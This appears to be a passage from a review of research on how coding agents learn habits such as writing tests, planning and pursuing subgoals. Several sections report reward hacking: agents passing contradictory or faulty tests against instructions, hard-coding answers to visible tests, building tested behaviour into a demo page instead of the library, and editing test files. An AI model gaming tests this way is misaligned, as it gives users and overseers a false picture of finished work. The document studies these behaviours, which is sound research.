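In a talk published as AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026), James Shi of Datacurve attributed the difference to a sentence in SWE-bench Pro's prompt. Shi summarized it as telling agents that the tests are handled and that they need not write any. VentureBeat quotes the prompt's instruction that agents "should not modify the testing logic or any of the tests". Taken literally, this forbids changing existing tests but not writing new ones.

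If agents write tests for a reason, it could be to leave the project with a permanent safeguard. Careful engineers usually add such tests with a new feature, and these are the tests Datacurve counted. An agent with this aim can reasonably stop once it learns that someone else has supplied the tests. An agent that tests to find out whether its code works should keep checking, because it cannot run the hidden tests. It might do so with temporary scripts, which Datacurve's figure would not include.

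Habit explains the drop equally well, because the prompt is part of what triggers a habit. If a model has learned to write tests when a request looks like an ordinary assignment, a sentence about tests being finished may make the request look too different to trigger the habit. The drop would also occur if the models were simply obeying the prompt, whatever had led them to write tests before.

The sentence may not be the only cause, because Datacurve compared two different sets of tasks. The reference solutions in its benchmark average 668 added lines of code, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro, and large new features need new tests more than small changes do. Datacurve also had only about 90 attempts per model on each benchmark, and it used a language model to classify them.

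A better experiment would use two versions of the same tasks. One version could tell the agent that graders have tests it cannot run, and the other could let the agent run them. An agent that writes tests to find out whether its code works should stop writing them only in the second version. If it stops equally often in both, the mention of graders' tests is probably the cause.

### Passing the test instead of doing the task

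A passing test is supposed to show that the work is done, but an agent can come to pursue the pass at the expense of the work. The risk depends on who wrote the test. In most benchmarks, an agent gets no credit for passing its own tests and can rewrite or delete inconvenient ones, so it has little to gain by cheating on them. A mistaken test can still mislead it, as happened to some agents in Liu and colleagues' study. When someone else has set the test and passing it counts as success, an agent can benefit from passing it in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

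*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents violate their instructions to pass tests. It altered existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written task, and a program could pass only by violating the instructions. The prompt told agents to follow the written task and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On SWE-bench tasks in which one test contradicted another, GPT-5 still passed in 54% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and OpenAI's o3 in 49%. When the alteration was a single wrong expected value, GPT-5 passed in 76% of cases on SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% on short programming puzzles.

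These rates depended heavily on the agent's other options. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end an attempt by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The two OpenAI models apparently did not aim to pass the tests regardless of the alternatives. Without the flagging option, a failed submission only brought feedback and another round, so passing may have been the only way they found to finish. The prompt also mattered. On short puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones.

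Newer models differ widely on problems of this kind. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat on it. The OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. When the instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see that the checker had accepted a teammate's cheat.

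The agent learned from the sentence about acceptance what would count as success, and in many cases pursued that, although the task and the rule had not changed. Vaid also tested whether the effect lasted by giving agents a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second in 70% of cases if they were still in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the earlier text being in the context window.

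Agents can also satisfy honest tests without finishing the task. In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), *SpecBench*, agents built 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. They could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. Zhao and colleagues score the difference as

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test the share of hidden ones. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gaps, measured at the 90th percentile, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

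Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating every positive gap as reward hacking. One agent did submit a "compiler" that only stored the answers to the visible tests. But a program can also fail where its features interact, because the agent didn't think about the interaction or couldn't get it right. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many gaps were due to lack of ability.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) separated the two explanations in *Building to the Test* by reading the delivered code. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other programmers could reuse. In six runs without outside tests, the agent delivered real but incomplete libraries, which later passed between 148 and 189 of 222 tests. In the other twelve runs, the agent could run the 222 tests but could not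 read their code. Eleven of the twelve results passed at least 221.

In seven of those eleven runs, the agent had built some of the tested behaviour into the demonstration page where the tests ran, and the library's own version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns in one such run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a run where the page used the library, the same change made 12 of them fail. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, because the agents had built working libraries when they had no outside tests to run. GPT-5.5 built tested behaviour into the page even in two runs whose instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

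With Claude Opus 4.7, the agent also wrote 10 or 11 test files in each of the three runs without outside tests, but none in the six runs with them. If it had been writing tests to check whether its code worked, it could now use the outside tests instead. But in those six runs it also left out the configuration file needed to publish the library, which it had included in every run without outside tests and which no outside test could replace. The agent may have left out both the file and its own tests because what it was aiming at no longer depended on them.

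## Where the behaviours come from: imitation, instruction and reward

Coding agents probably learn from reward to make other people's tests pass, because most of their training rewards this. Their habit of writing test files may come instead from human-written text, a stronger model's trajectories, or an instruction included in every training attempt.

### Text by people, trajectories by models

People publish finished work more often than records of how they reached it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 documents of mathematical web text for four behaviours: verification (checking an intermediate result), backtracking (giving up an approach that fails), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the desired answer). Verification and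 backtracking were infrequent, even in this mathematical text. Public code probably omits similar steps. A published bug fix usually contains the corrected code and perhaps a permanent test, but not the throwaway commands the programmer used to find the fault.

Training on demonstrations supplies those missing steps. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) collected 3,321 trajectories in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had completed a repair task, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to reproduce them. Their scaffold prescribed no workflow, so Qwen learned its order of work largely from Claude. Qwen's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 34.4%. When it was trained on Claude's actions without the thoughts that preceded them, it reached only 30.4%.

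Keeping only successful trajectories favours useful steps slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher writes tests in half of its attempts, and succeeds in 45% of the attempts with tests and 35% of those without. Tests then appear in 56% of its successes (0.45 / 0.80), so the student learns to write them slightly more often than the teacher does. If the teacher also updates a changelog in 80% of its attempts, and this never affects the result, changelogs appear in 80% of its successes too, so the student also learns to update them.

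Copying need not produce a rigid habit, though. If the teacher skips reproducing a bug when the cause is obvious, its trajectories include examples of this, and a student with enough of them can learn when to skip the step. Such a student would drop useless steps when tested on familiar kinds of task, but it might not on an unfamiliar task, where it has no example to copy.

### Instructions in the training prompt

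The instructions a model receives during training can also shape what it does afterwards. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B on about 30,000 mathematics problems, each with a different prompt. The prompts were instructions to reason step by step, to plan, to write code, to recall relevant knowledge, or to use examples that the prompt did not contain. Half of the reward depended on the answer and half on whether the model put its work inside the required tags, such as tags around the plan.

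The copy trained to plan showed the most planning. It averaged 45.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 40.6% for the untrained model and 47.0% for the copy trained to reason step by step. Both kinds of training raised the average, but there is no sign that planning was the reason.

The copy trained to write code often followed the routine when it served no purpose. It solved the problem in words, then added a code block containing only a comment that no code was necessary. The tags still earned the format reward. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, did worse under the planning prompt. It learned to produce correctly tagged text but neglected the answers, so its average score fell from 31.9% to 13.2%, with zero on all three mathematics benchmarks.

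However, an instruction does not always produce the behaviour it describes. The copy told to use nonexistent examples ended up with the fewest references to examples and the highest average score, 47.6%. Its format reward required the tags but could not ensure that the text between them followed the prompt.

Coding agents receive instructions of this kind throughout training, because the scaffold's prompt is part of every attempt. A model trained under prompts that recommend reproducing a bug and checking the fix could keep doing both when the prompt no longer mentions them. This might partly explain the default workflows that some models followed when Liu and colleagues gave them no plan.

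### How reward acts on one behaviour

Suppose that an agent writes tests with probability p. It succeeds at rate q₁ when it writes them and q₀ when it does not. If success earns 1 and failure 0, its average reward is

J = p q₁ + (1 − p) q₀

Training adjusts p through the model's internal scores, which correspond to log-odds: z = ln[p / (1 − p)]. A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

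dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀)

This gradient measures how strongly reward pushes the log-odds of writing tests. It depends on how much tests help, how often the agent writes them and how often it leaves them out. With invented success rates of q₁ = 0.45 and q₀ = 0.35, the gradient is as follows.

| Chance of writing tests, p | p(1 − p) | Push on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.00475 |
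| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.00475 |

Reward cannot teach an agent to write tests if it never writes any, even though tests would gain it ten percentage points. If the agent writes tests 5% of the time, reward pushes it towards writing them about a fifth as strongly as it would at 50%. If the benefit stays the same and training moves the log-odds of writing tests in proportion to this push, going from 1% to 50% takes more than four times as many updates as going from 5% to 50%. A few demonstrations that make a rare behaviour slightly more common can therefore greatly reduce the reinforcement learning needed.

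When a step makes no difference to success, q₁ equals q₀ and the average push is zero at every value of p. If copying left a model updating changelogs in 80% of its attempts, and the updates don't affect success, training with a reward that ignores effort will not, on average, change that rate. If a penalty for effort lowers the reward by c whenever the model writes tests, the push becomes p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀ − c), and training slowly removes tests that raise the chance of success by less than c.

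This could explain why GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files in the trajectories that Chen and colleagues studied, while some other models nearly always did. When test files barely affect success, reward may leave each model writing them about as often as it learned to in other stages of training.

The formula gives an average, and any one batch of attempts differs from it by chance. With the same invented rates, the typical error in the estimated push is as large as the push itself after about 95 attempts when p is 0.5, and after about 540 when p is 0.05. A lucky batch can therefore strengthen a useless step. Long training runs reduce this problem. One run in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) had almost 14,000 attempts, enough for most of the chance pushes on a common step to cancel out.

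Shared credit can have a more lasting effect because the same parameters influence many of a model's choices. An update that makes an agent more thorough might increase both useful tests and summaries that nobody reads. *DeepSWE* (Agentica and Together AI, 2025), which introduced the coding agent DeepSWE-Preview, describes a related problem. An agent may write a correct fix in its first ten steps and then edit unrelated files until it reaches a limit on time, steps or context window. If the tests still pass, the reward reinforces the pointless edits along with the fix. The developers therefore excluded every attempt that reached one of these limits, whatever its result. In a trial with a smaller model, this prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

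### Which tasks carry a signal

Current methods usually compare several attempts at the same task, and learn nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that all eight attempts in a group have the same result is

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

Mehta and colleagues calculate this as 43% when q is 0.1 and 66% when it is 0.05. The same calculation applies to behaviour. If an agent writes tests in 5% of its attempts, about 66% of groups of eight contain no attempt with tests, so those groups can't be used to compare testing directly with not testing.

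Developers respond by choosing tasks of medium difficulty. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept only repair tasks that a model had solved in one, two or three of four trials. Before this selection, the model had failed all four trials on 72.7% of the tasks and succeeded in all four on 13.4%. An agent trained on a random sample of the unfiltered tasks ended with the same performance it started with, while agents trained on the selected tasks improved.

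This selection may have a side effect on the agent's habits. An agent could learn that a plan or a test is unnecessary from the tasks it always solves, but those tasks provide no training signal when the reward counts only success. An agent trained mostly on tasks where checking sometimes decides the result may keep checking its work on every task.

### Two small models and a number puzzle

Gandhi and colleagues tested directly whether training by reward depends on behaviours the model already has. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with the same method and a reward for correct answers. Both began with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

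Before training, Qwen already showed all four behaviours much more often than Llama. About 30 steps into training, its answers became longer and more accurate as verification and backtracking increased. Llama showed little verification or backtracking throughout. This fits the formula, but the two models differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed the behaviours directly.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sets of Countdown solutions, each using only specified behaviours, and fine-tuned the two models on 1,000 solutions from each set. Every set included backtracking, alone or with other behaviours. After this "priming", Llama improved greatly under the same reinforcement learning, and matched or exceeded Qwen. Llama stayed at 30% to 35% when the priming examples contained no reasoning, or only placeholder text as long as the real reasoning, so extra length alone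 did not cause the improvement. The examples without reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped trying out the behaviours it had shown earlier.

Surprisingly, Llama learned just as well from examples whose answers were all wrong as from correct ones, provided that the examples showed the four behaviours. They evidently helped by making checking and backtracking common enough for reward to strengthen, rather than by teaching Llama how to solve the puzzles.

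General text could have the same effect. Gandhi and colleagues took mathematical documents that contained the behaviours and others that mostly lacked them, and had a model rewrite both groups as questions with reasoning and answers. Further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from the first group let Llama match Qwen after reinforcement learning, while the same amount from the second group brought limited improvement. The documents had human sources, but the model had instructions to include the behaviours when it rewrote the first group, so the experiment doesn't isolate what people's own words can teach.

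After Llama had learned all four behaviours from examples, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting persisted, however, when the examples had paired it only with backtracking. In a puzzle with three or four numbers, announcing an intermediate target may add little if the model already checks its results. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have left too little room for all four behaviours.

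"Subgoal setting" here means writing down an intermediate target, and a model can pursue a target without doing so. Qwen similarly stopped writing down its checks as training went on. Earlier in training it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another, without comment, until it found one that worked. A count of written checks would have fallen, although the model was still comparing each result with the target.

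Later studies complicate this account. Taveekitworachai and colleagues counted the same four behaviours in their trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B and found that the totals did not track performance. With most of their prompts, the models showed fewer of these behaviours after training than before. The researchers suggest that the four categories may not suit models trained to work in other ways.

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write and run short programs while solving 107 types of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning brought little improvement unless the models had first learned from 6,500 correct trajectories by GPT-4o, which supports Gandhi and colleagues. But adding an equal number of wrong trajectories made the results worse and less stable. These were failed attempts by GPT-4o, whereas the wrong examples in the Countdown study came from Claude,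 which had instructions to display particular behaviours.

More demonstrations do not always help either. Agentica and Together AI applied reinforcement learning to four versions of their base model that had already learned from trajectories of newer Claude models, and none had improved after 100 rounds. They do not establish why, but a model trained to imitate one teacher closely may try too few different approaches for reinforcement learning to favour better ones over worse ones.

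### Coding agents before and after reinforcement learning

The agent DeepSWE-Preview was trained without a separate demonstration stage. Agentica and Together AI started from Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B and trained it on about 4,500 repair tasks from Jain and colleagues' collection. The reward was 1 if the selected tests passed within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Over 200 training steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

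The developers report that the agent also learned to consider edge cases (unusual inputs that often break a program) and to look for the project's existing tests. In their main example, the agent passes its own reproduction test, thinks about other inputs, writes a longer script to try them, and then runs the existing tests. They present this as an anecdote and do not report how often the agent did this before and after training.

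They also describe the agent as trained "from scratch" with reinforcement learning only, but this leaves out the model's earlier training. Qwen3-32B had already been through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant that reasons and follows instructions. It could solve nearly a quarter of the bugs before their first training step. Reward may have made it test more often or more thoroughly, but the model had already learned to imitate programmers.

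The same caution applies to Cursor's *Composer*, which announced the predecessor of Composer 2. Cursor states that during reinforcement learning the model learned by itself to make complex searches, correct errors found by a code checker, and write and run unit tests (tests of small parts of a program), but does not report how often it did so. Cursor also rewarded efficient use of tools, which is some evidence that the tests were useful, because a test that never helped should have become less common. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the incentive, which the announcement does not state.

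Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in the OpenHands scaffold, with a reward of 1 or 0 for each finished repair. They then used a program to count behaviours in 420 trajectories from the start of the run and 420 from the end.

| Behaviour | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
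| Solves the task after a command has failed | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Files examined before the first edit | 3.5 | 6.9 |

The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. The odds that a trajectory included rereading rose most, about 19-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for running the tests and 1.8-fold for reproducing the failure. The small change in the last of these does not show that it was useless, because reward has a weak effect on such rare behaviour. Reproducing the failure started at 6.7%, so the same benefit would reinforce it only about half as strongly as a behaviour that started at 85%.

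Part of the increase could come from longer attempts. The average attempt grew from 47 rounds to 83, and an agent that takes more steps is more likely to reread a file or run the tests at least once. Some of the extra work was unproductive. On a separate set of validation tasks, the share of attempts that used up their budget by repeating themselves rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. The table also covers only running the project's tests, not writing new ones, which is the most relevant count here.

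Chen, Liu and colleagues come closer to that count. They had GPT-4o judge whether each trajectory included code written to check an earlier answer. In one example, their model solved a puzzle about stacked blocks and then wrote a second program to verify the moves. The share of trajectories with such checks rose substantially during reinforcement learning, even though the reward included a small deduction for using more than six rounds.

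Training can also change what an agent tests without making it test more. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 of the company's tasks. On repair and feature tasks, the reward was the share of the requested checks that passed, or zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. The model's score on Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark rose from 31.0% to 43.4%.

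Both versions of the model tested their code often. In one task, a program had to accept default values in functions with and without names. The original model wrote code that worked only for functions without names, and it tested only functions of that kind, so its tests could not expose the error. The trained model began with the specification's example of a named function and then tried several other forms, which could reveal whether it had misread the task.

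In a more striking case, the trained model had to write a program to decompress files in an environment with no tool for compressing them. It first wrote a compressor so that it could create test files and check whether its decompressor recovered the originals. Nobody had asked for a compressor, and the training tasks included none. A fixed routine does not explain this step well, although the model may have read about testing a program in both directions, since programmers describe the technique in public.

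Mehta and colleagues chose these examples mostly from tasks that the original model had failed and the trained one had passed, so improvements in testing were easier to find. They did not count how often each version tested the requirement rather than its own code. Their results also show that reward does not always make an agent do more. After training, the median trajectory on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98, whereas Du and colleagues' agent worked for longer.

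Better tests also help more with the task, so reward can reinforce test-writing more strongly. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained one agent to write tests and another to repair code using the results. It reports that replacing the untrained tester's tests with the trained tester's raised the share of bugs solved on SWE-bench Verified by 6.8 percentage points with an untrained repair agent and by 8.0 points with a trained one. An agent whose early tests are poor may get little reward for writing them, and so have little chance to learn to write better ones.

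Reward strengthens any behaviour that earns it, including cheating. Before Du and colleagues added safeguards, agents read the project's saved history, where the official fix might have been, in between 4.6% and 20.5% of attempts, and edited test files in between 2.4% and 19.4%. If those attempts had earned rewards, the formula would have treated these steps exactly like a useful test.

### Planning without human text

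A language model's written plan depends on imitation at least for its language, but planning itself does not require imitation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examines an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward in the game, without human text. It was "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no procedure for simulating the results of its moves.

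The researchers trained simple detectors, called probes, to read concepts relevant to planning from the agent's internal activity. They found plans that predicted the long-term effects of its actions. Altering those plans changed the agent's behaviour, so the plans helped to select its moves. The ability to plan appeared during training at the same time as the agent began to perform better when it had more time to compute, which is another sign of planning. Its planning method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

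The Sokoban agent cannot have learned to plan by copying. Reward was enough, because planning could develop gradually from internal computations that already varied. A coding agent's numbered list of steps is different, because a model with no experience of language would almost never produce one by chance, and reward would have nothing to strengthen. A missing written plan is weak evidence against planning, since the Sokoban agent planned without writing anything.

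### Subgoals built into the training

Some designers build subgoals into the agent. *HiPER* (2026) observes that successful language model agents already tend to work in implicit stages, and makes those stages explicit. Training assigns separate credit to the choice of subgoal, the decision to keep or replace it, and the action, so it need not reward a pointless change of subgoal just because the action was good.

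Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, who added their penalties for short-lived and stale subgoals to HiPER, set out how this credit works. Let β be the probability of switching, V_new the reward the agent can expect after writing a new subgoal, and V_old the reward it can expect if it keeps the old one. With y = 1 for a switch and y = 0 for keeping, the decision receives credit of

(y − β)(V_new − V_old)

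If β is 0.5, V_new is 0.6 and V_old is 0.5, switching receives +0.05 and keeping receives −0.05. The average push on the log-odds of switching is β(1 − β)(V_new − V_old), which has the same form as the push on writing tests. Sutton and colleagues' rule for breaking off an option uses the same comparison of values. A well-trained agent of this kind should drop a subgoal when another is worth more.

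HiPER's agents nevertheless often replaced a subgoal after a single turn, possibly because training rescales the credits in each batch to a standard size. When the two values are nearly equal, small errors in estimating them can then matter as much as a real difference. The built-in structure still helped. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, HiPER completed 83% of simulated household tasks, compared with 38% and 59% for two methods without explicit subgoals. With a weaker Llama model, the added penalties raised HiPER's success from 29% to 52%. Each figure averages three runs.

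Other designers reward the subgoals themselves. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to use websites. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked whether the agent had reached each milestone. Agents without such training often got stuck, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro did so midway through nearly half of its attempts. With milestone rewards, Google's Gemma3-12B rose from 6.4% to 43.0% on a benchmark of web tasks. WebRL, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning, had already reached 38.4%, so much of that rise might have been possible without these milestones.

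A reward for milestones can turn a means into something worth pursuing for its own sake. Theory offers a way to prevent this, known as potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s) for progress and replaces the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that γ is 1 and that Φ is 0 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has found the right product page, and 0 again when the attempt ends. Reaching the page earns 0.5, and ending the attempt takes the 0.5 away. The agent gets earlier feedback, but only the completed purchase leaves it better off.

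Wang, Gooding and colleagues use a looser approach, as most practical systems do, because a suitable Φ is rarely available for complicated tasks. The exact guarantee no longer holds under this approach. If an agent keeps its reward for reaching the product page even if it fails to buy anything, it may learn to reach product pages even when doing so brings it no closer to a purchase. This behaviour would look like a habit in a trajectory, but it would come from the reward for the subgoal.

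## Whether agents drop a subgoal that has become useless

If product pages stopped leading to purchases, an agent that visited them only to buy something should stop visiting them. An agent that visited them out of habit, or because visiting had become an end in itself, should continue. Making a step useless is therefore the clearest test for agents, and it follows the same idea as devaluing the food pellet in experiments on rats.

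The test does not separate agents that keep doing a useless step out of habit from agents that value its result. Forbidding the step can help, because only an agent that values the result should look for another way to get it.

### Keys without chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that an agent in a video game kept pursuing a subgoal when it was no longer useful. The agent, a neural network with no training on text, moved through mazes containing keys and chests. It picked up any key it reached, and each key opened one chest. It earned a reward for every chest it opened and nothing for keys. In training, the mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. After 200 million training steps on 100,000 levels, the researchers switched to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In a maze with eight keys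 and four chests, only four of the keys would be useful.

The agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The discount factor in training was 0.999 per step, so a 50-step detour reduced the value of a chest by only about 5%. Langosco and colleagues report a much lower average reward in the test mazes than in training. However, they do not count the surplus keys, and the reward also depends on how many chests a maze contains.

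They describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible, which would make keys an end in themselves. But the game showed the agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them, which suggests it had learned something simpler. An agent that aimed to own keys would have no reason to chase the ones it already had. It may have mistaken the display for part of the maze, or it may just have learned to move towards anything that looked like a key. This second explanation would be closer to a habit, although the agent could carry it out in mazes it had never seen.

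### Why training can leave such an agent in place

The agent never met a useless key in training, so reward could not favour collecting useful keys over collecting all keys. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a few useless keys might not have been enough to correct this. Suppose that the total reward in any task lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training tasks in which pursuing a substitute goal, such as keys, can cost the agent reward on the true goal, such as chests. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses nothing on the other tasks and at most 1 on these, so its average loss is at most

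(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce the agent that pursues keys. If that agent can then lose more than C on each of a share β of later tasks, its average loss can exceed βC. With α at 1%, ε at 2%, β at 90% and C at 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training and can lose more than 0.45 afterwards. The theorem shows only that such an increase is possible.

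One remedy is to train agents on more tasks in which the two goals conflict. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced their agent's tendency to run past the coin by placing it randomly in 2% of training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead trained agents on the tasks where the agents fell furthest short of the best possible result. In theory this rules out the problem, and in their mazes it made agents more likely to pursue the true goal, though not always.

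Coding agents rewarded only for the result seldom face such conflicts over testing, so an agent that tests for the sake of testing could do as well in training as one that tests to improve the result.

### A language model and an unneeded key

The grid-world experiment by Arghal and colleagues was similar, but their model, gpt-oss-20b, had no training on the task. The model saw a text map of the whole grid and chose one move at a time, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers used grids with a locked door, grids without one, and a third kind that had two equally short routes with a key on one of them. They paired each grid of the third kind with a copy without the key. They ran the model about 100 times on each kind, with a limit of 30 steps.

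| | Key and door | Key, no door | Two routes, key on one | Two routes, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Moves on a shortest route | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Took the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | (no key) |

The model's S for fetching the key is 1.00 − 0.17 = 0.83, about the same as that of the invented Agent B. For the most part, the key was a subgoal that the model dropped once it became useless.

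It is harder to measure how much the model still tended to move towards the key. In the grids without a door, 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, but it made so few non-optimal moves that these detours were only about 2% of all moves. The 75% also needs to be compared with chance, because from many squares two of the four directions lead closer to any given object. A model that made mistakes at random would therefore often move towards the key.

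In the grids with two routes, the model took the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would be expected to take it in half. With about 100 runs, the 95% interval is roughly 58% to 76%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the model might have preferred that route anyway, for instance because it tends to move right before it moves down. Counting how often it took the same route in the paired grids without a key could settle this. Arghal and colleagues instead report that the paired paths overlapped by 66% on average, but two runs on the same grid would also differ, because the model chooses its moves partly at random.

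Both routes in these grids were equally short, so taking the key did not make the trip longer. The result therefore suggests a preference for keys rather than persistence with a wasteful step. Arghal and colleagues also write that the key lowered the model's success rate, but a four-point difference between two sets of about 100 runs could easily be due to chance.

The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained had used keys to earn its rewards. Arghal and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b no reward for anything in these grids, so its pull toward keys is not necessarily a subgoal that training turned into a goal in its own right. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, which it could have learned from human text. The pull could also come from their prompt, which explains how keys and doors work and marks as important the sentence "You must pick up the key before you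 can open the door". A model that gave this sentence too much weight might fetch a key even when there was no door to open.

An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by renaming the objects and keeping the rules, so that a "stone" removes a "hedge". The behaviour should disappear if the word "key" caused it, but remain if the instructions did. Either cause would make the behaviour more like a habit than an end, because something in the situation would be triggering it.

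### What the model's activity contained

A model might also have a plan that does not show in its moves. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b just before it began to reason about a move and just after it finished. One probe, which reconstructed the map, identified about 75% of the squares correctly before the reasoning and 60% after. It tended to place the model and its goal near their true positions but not exactly on them.

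Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it could not work out later moves from earlier ones. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from the model's activity before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activity afterward. The later activity gave better predictions for the first four moves. The earlier activity gave better predictions for longer sequences, and the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as the model shifting during reasoning from a rough longer plan to choosing the next move.

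Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but a probe could beat that by learning which sequences are common, since paths through a grid often continue in one direction for several squares. The researchers also replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. When they did this in one layer of the network at a time, the model's move did not change in any of 456 runs. It always changed when they replaced all the layers together. The probes found information about the map and the coming moves, but the experiment did not show that the model used that information where the probes found it.

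All these probes used ordinary grids without keys, so they cannot show whether the model still represented the key as something to reach after the door was gone. Training a probe to find the key's position and checking whether predicted plans led there would test this directly.

### An easier subgoal that comes too early

A model can also be drawn to a subgoal too early. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Each model chose actions from a list and gave a probability for every option. Some tasks had subgoals that could be completed in any order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, while others had a fixed order, such as heating a mug before putting it on a side table. The decision model JEV completed 70.8% of the tasks with two independent subgoals and 14.7% of those with a fixed order. The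 other five models also did worse when order mattered.

The researchers then collected 116 moments when the model was at the destination with an object it had not yet heated, cooled or cleaned. JEV gave a probability of 63.8% to putting the object down and 14.6% to the step that had to come first. When the researchers shortened the goal from "put a heated mug on the side table" to "heat a mug", the first probability fell to 2.5% and the second rose to 77.6%. All six models shifted in the same direction.

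This experiment was about the order of actions, since the full task did require putting the mug on the table. But shortening the goal also made that action useless, and JEV almost entirely dropped it. We would expect this if putting the mug down were a subgoal, but also if the words "on the side table" had been the cue for it, because the shorter goal no longer contained them. One could distinguish these explanations with a goal that keeps the words but doesn't require the action, such as "heat the mug that belongs on the side table".

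The models could apparently identify the required step but gave it too little weight when an easier one was available. A general reminder to consider the order of steps changed success rates by no more than about five percentage points. Adding a worked example with a heated mug raised them by 11 to 17 points for three of the models, but the strongest did slightly worse. The study's three general-purpose language models did not use reasoning, which might have helped them look ahead.

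### After the fix is right

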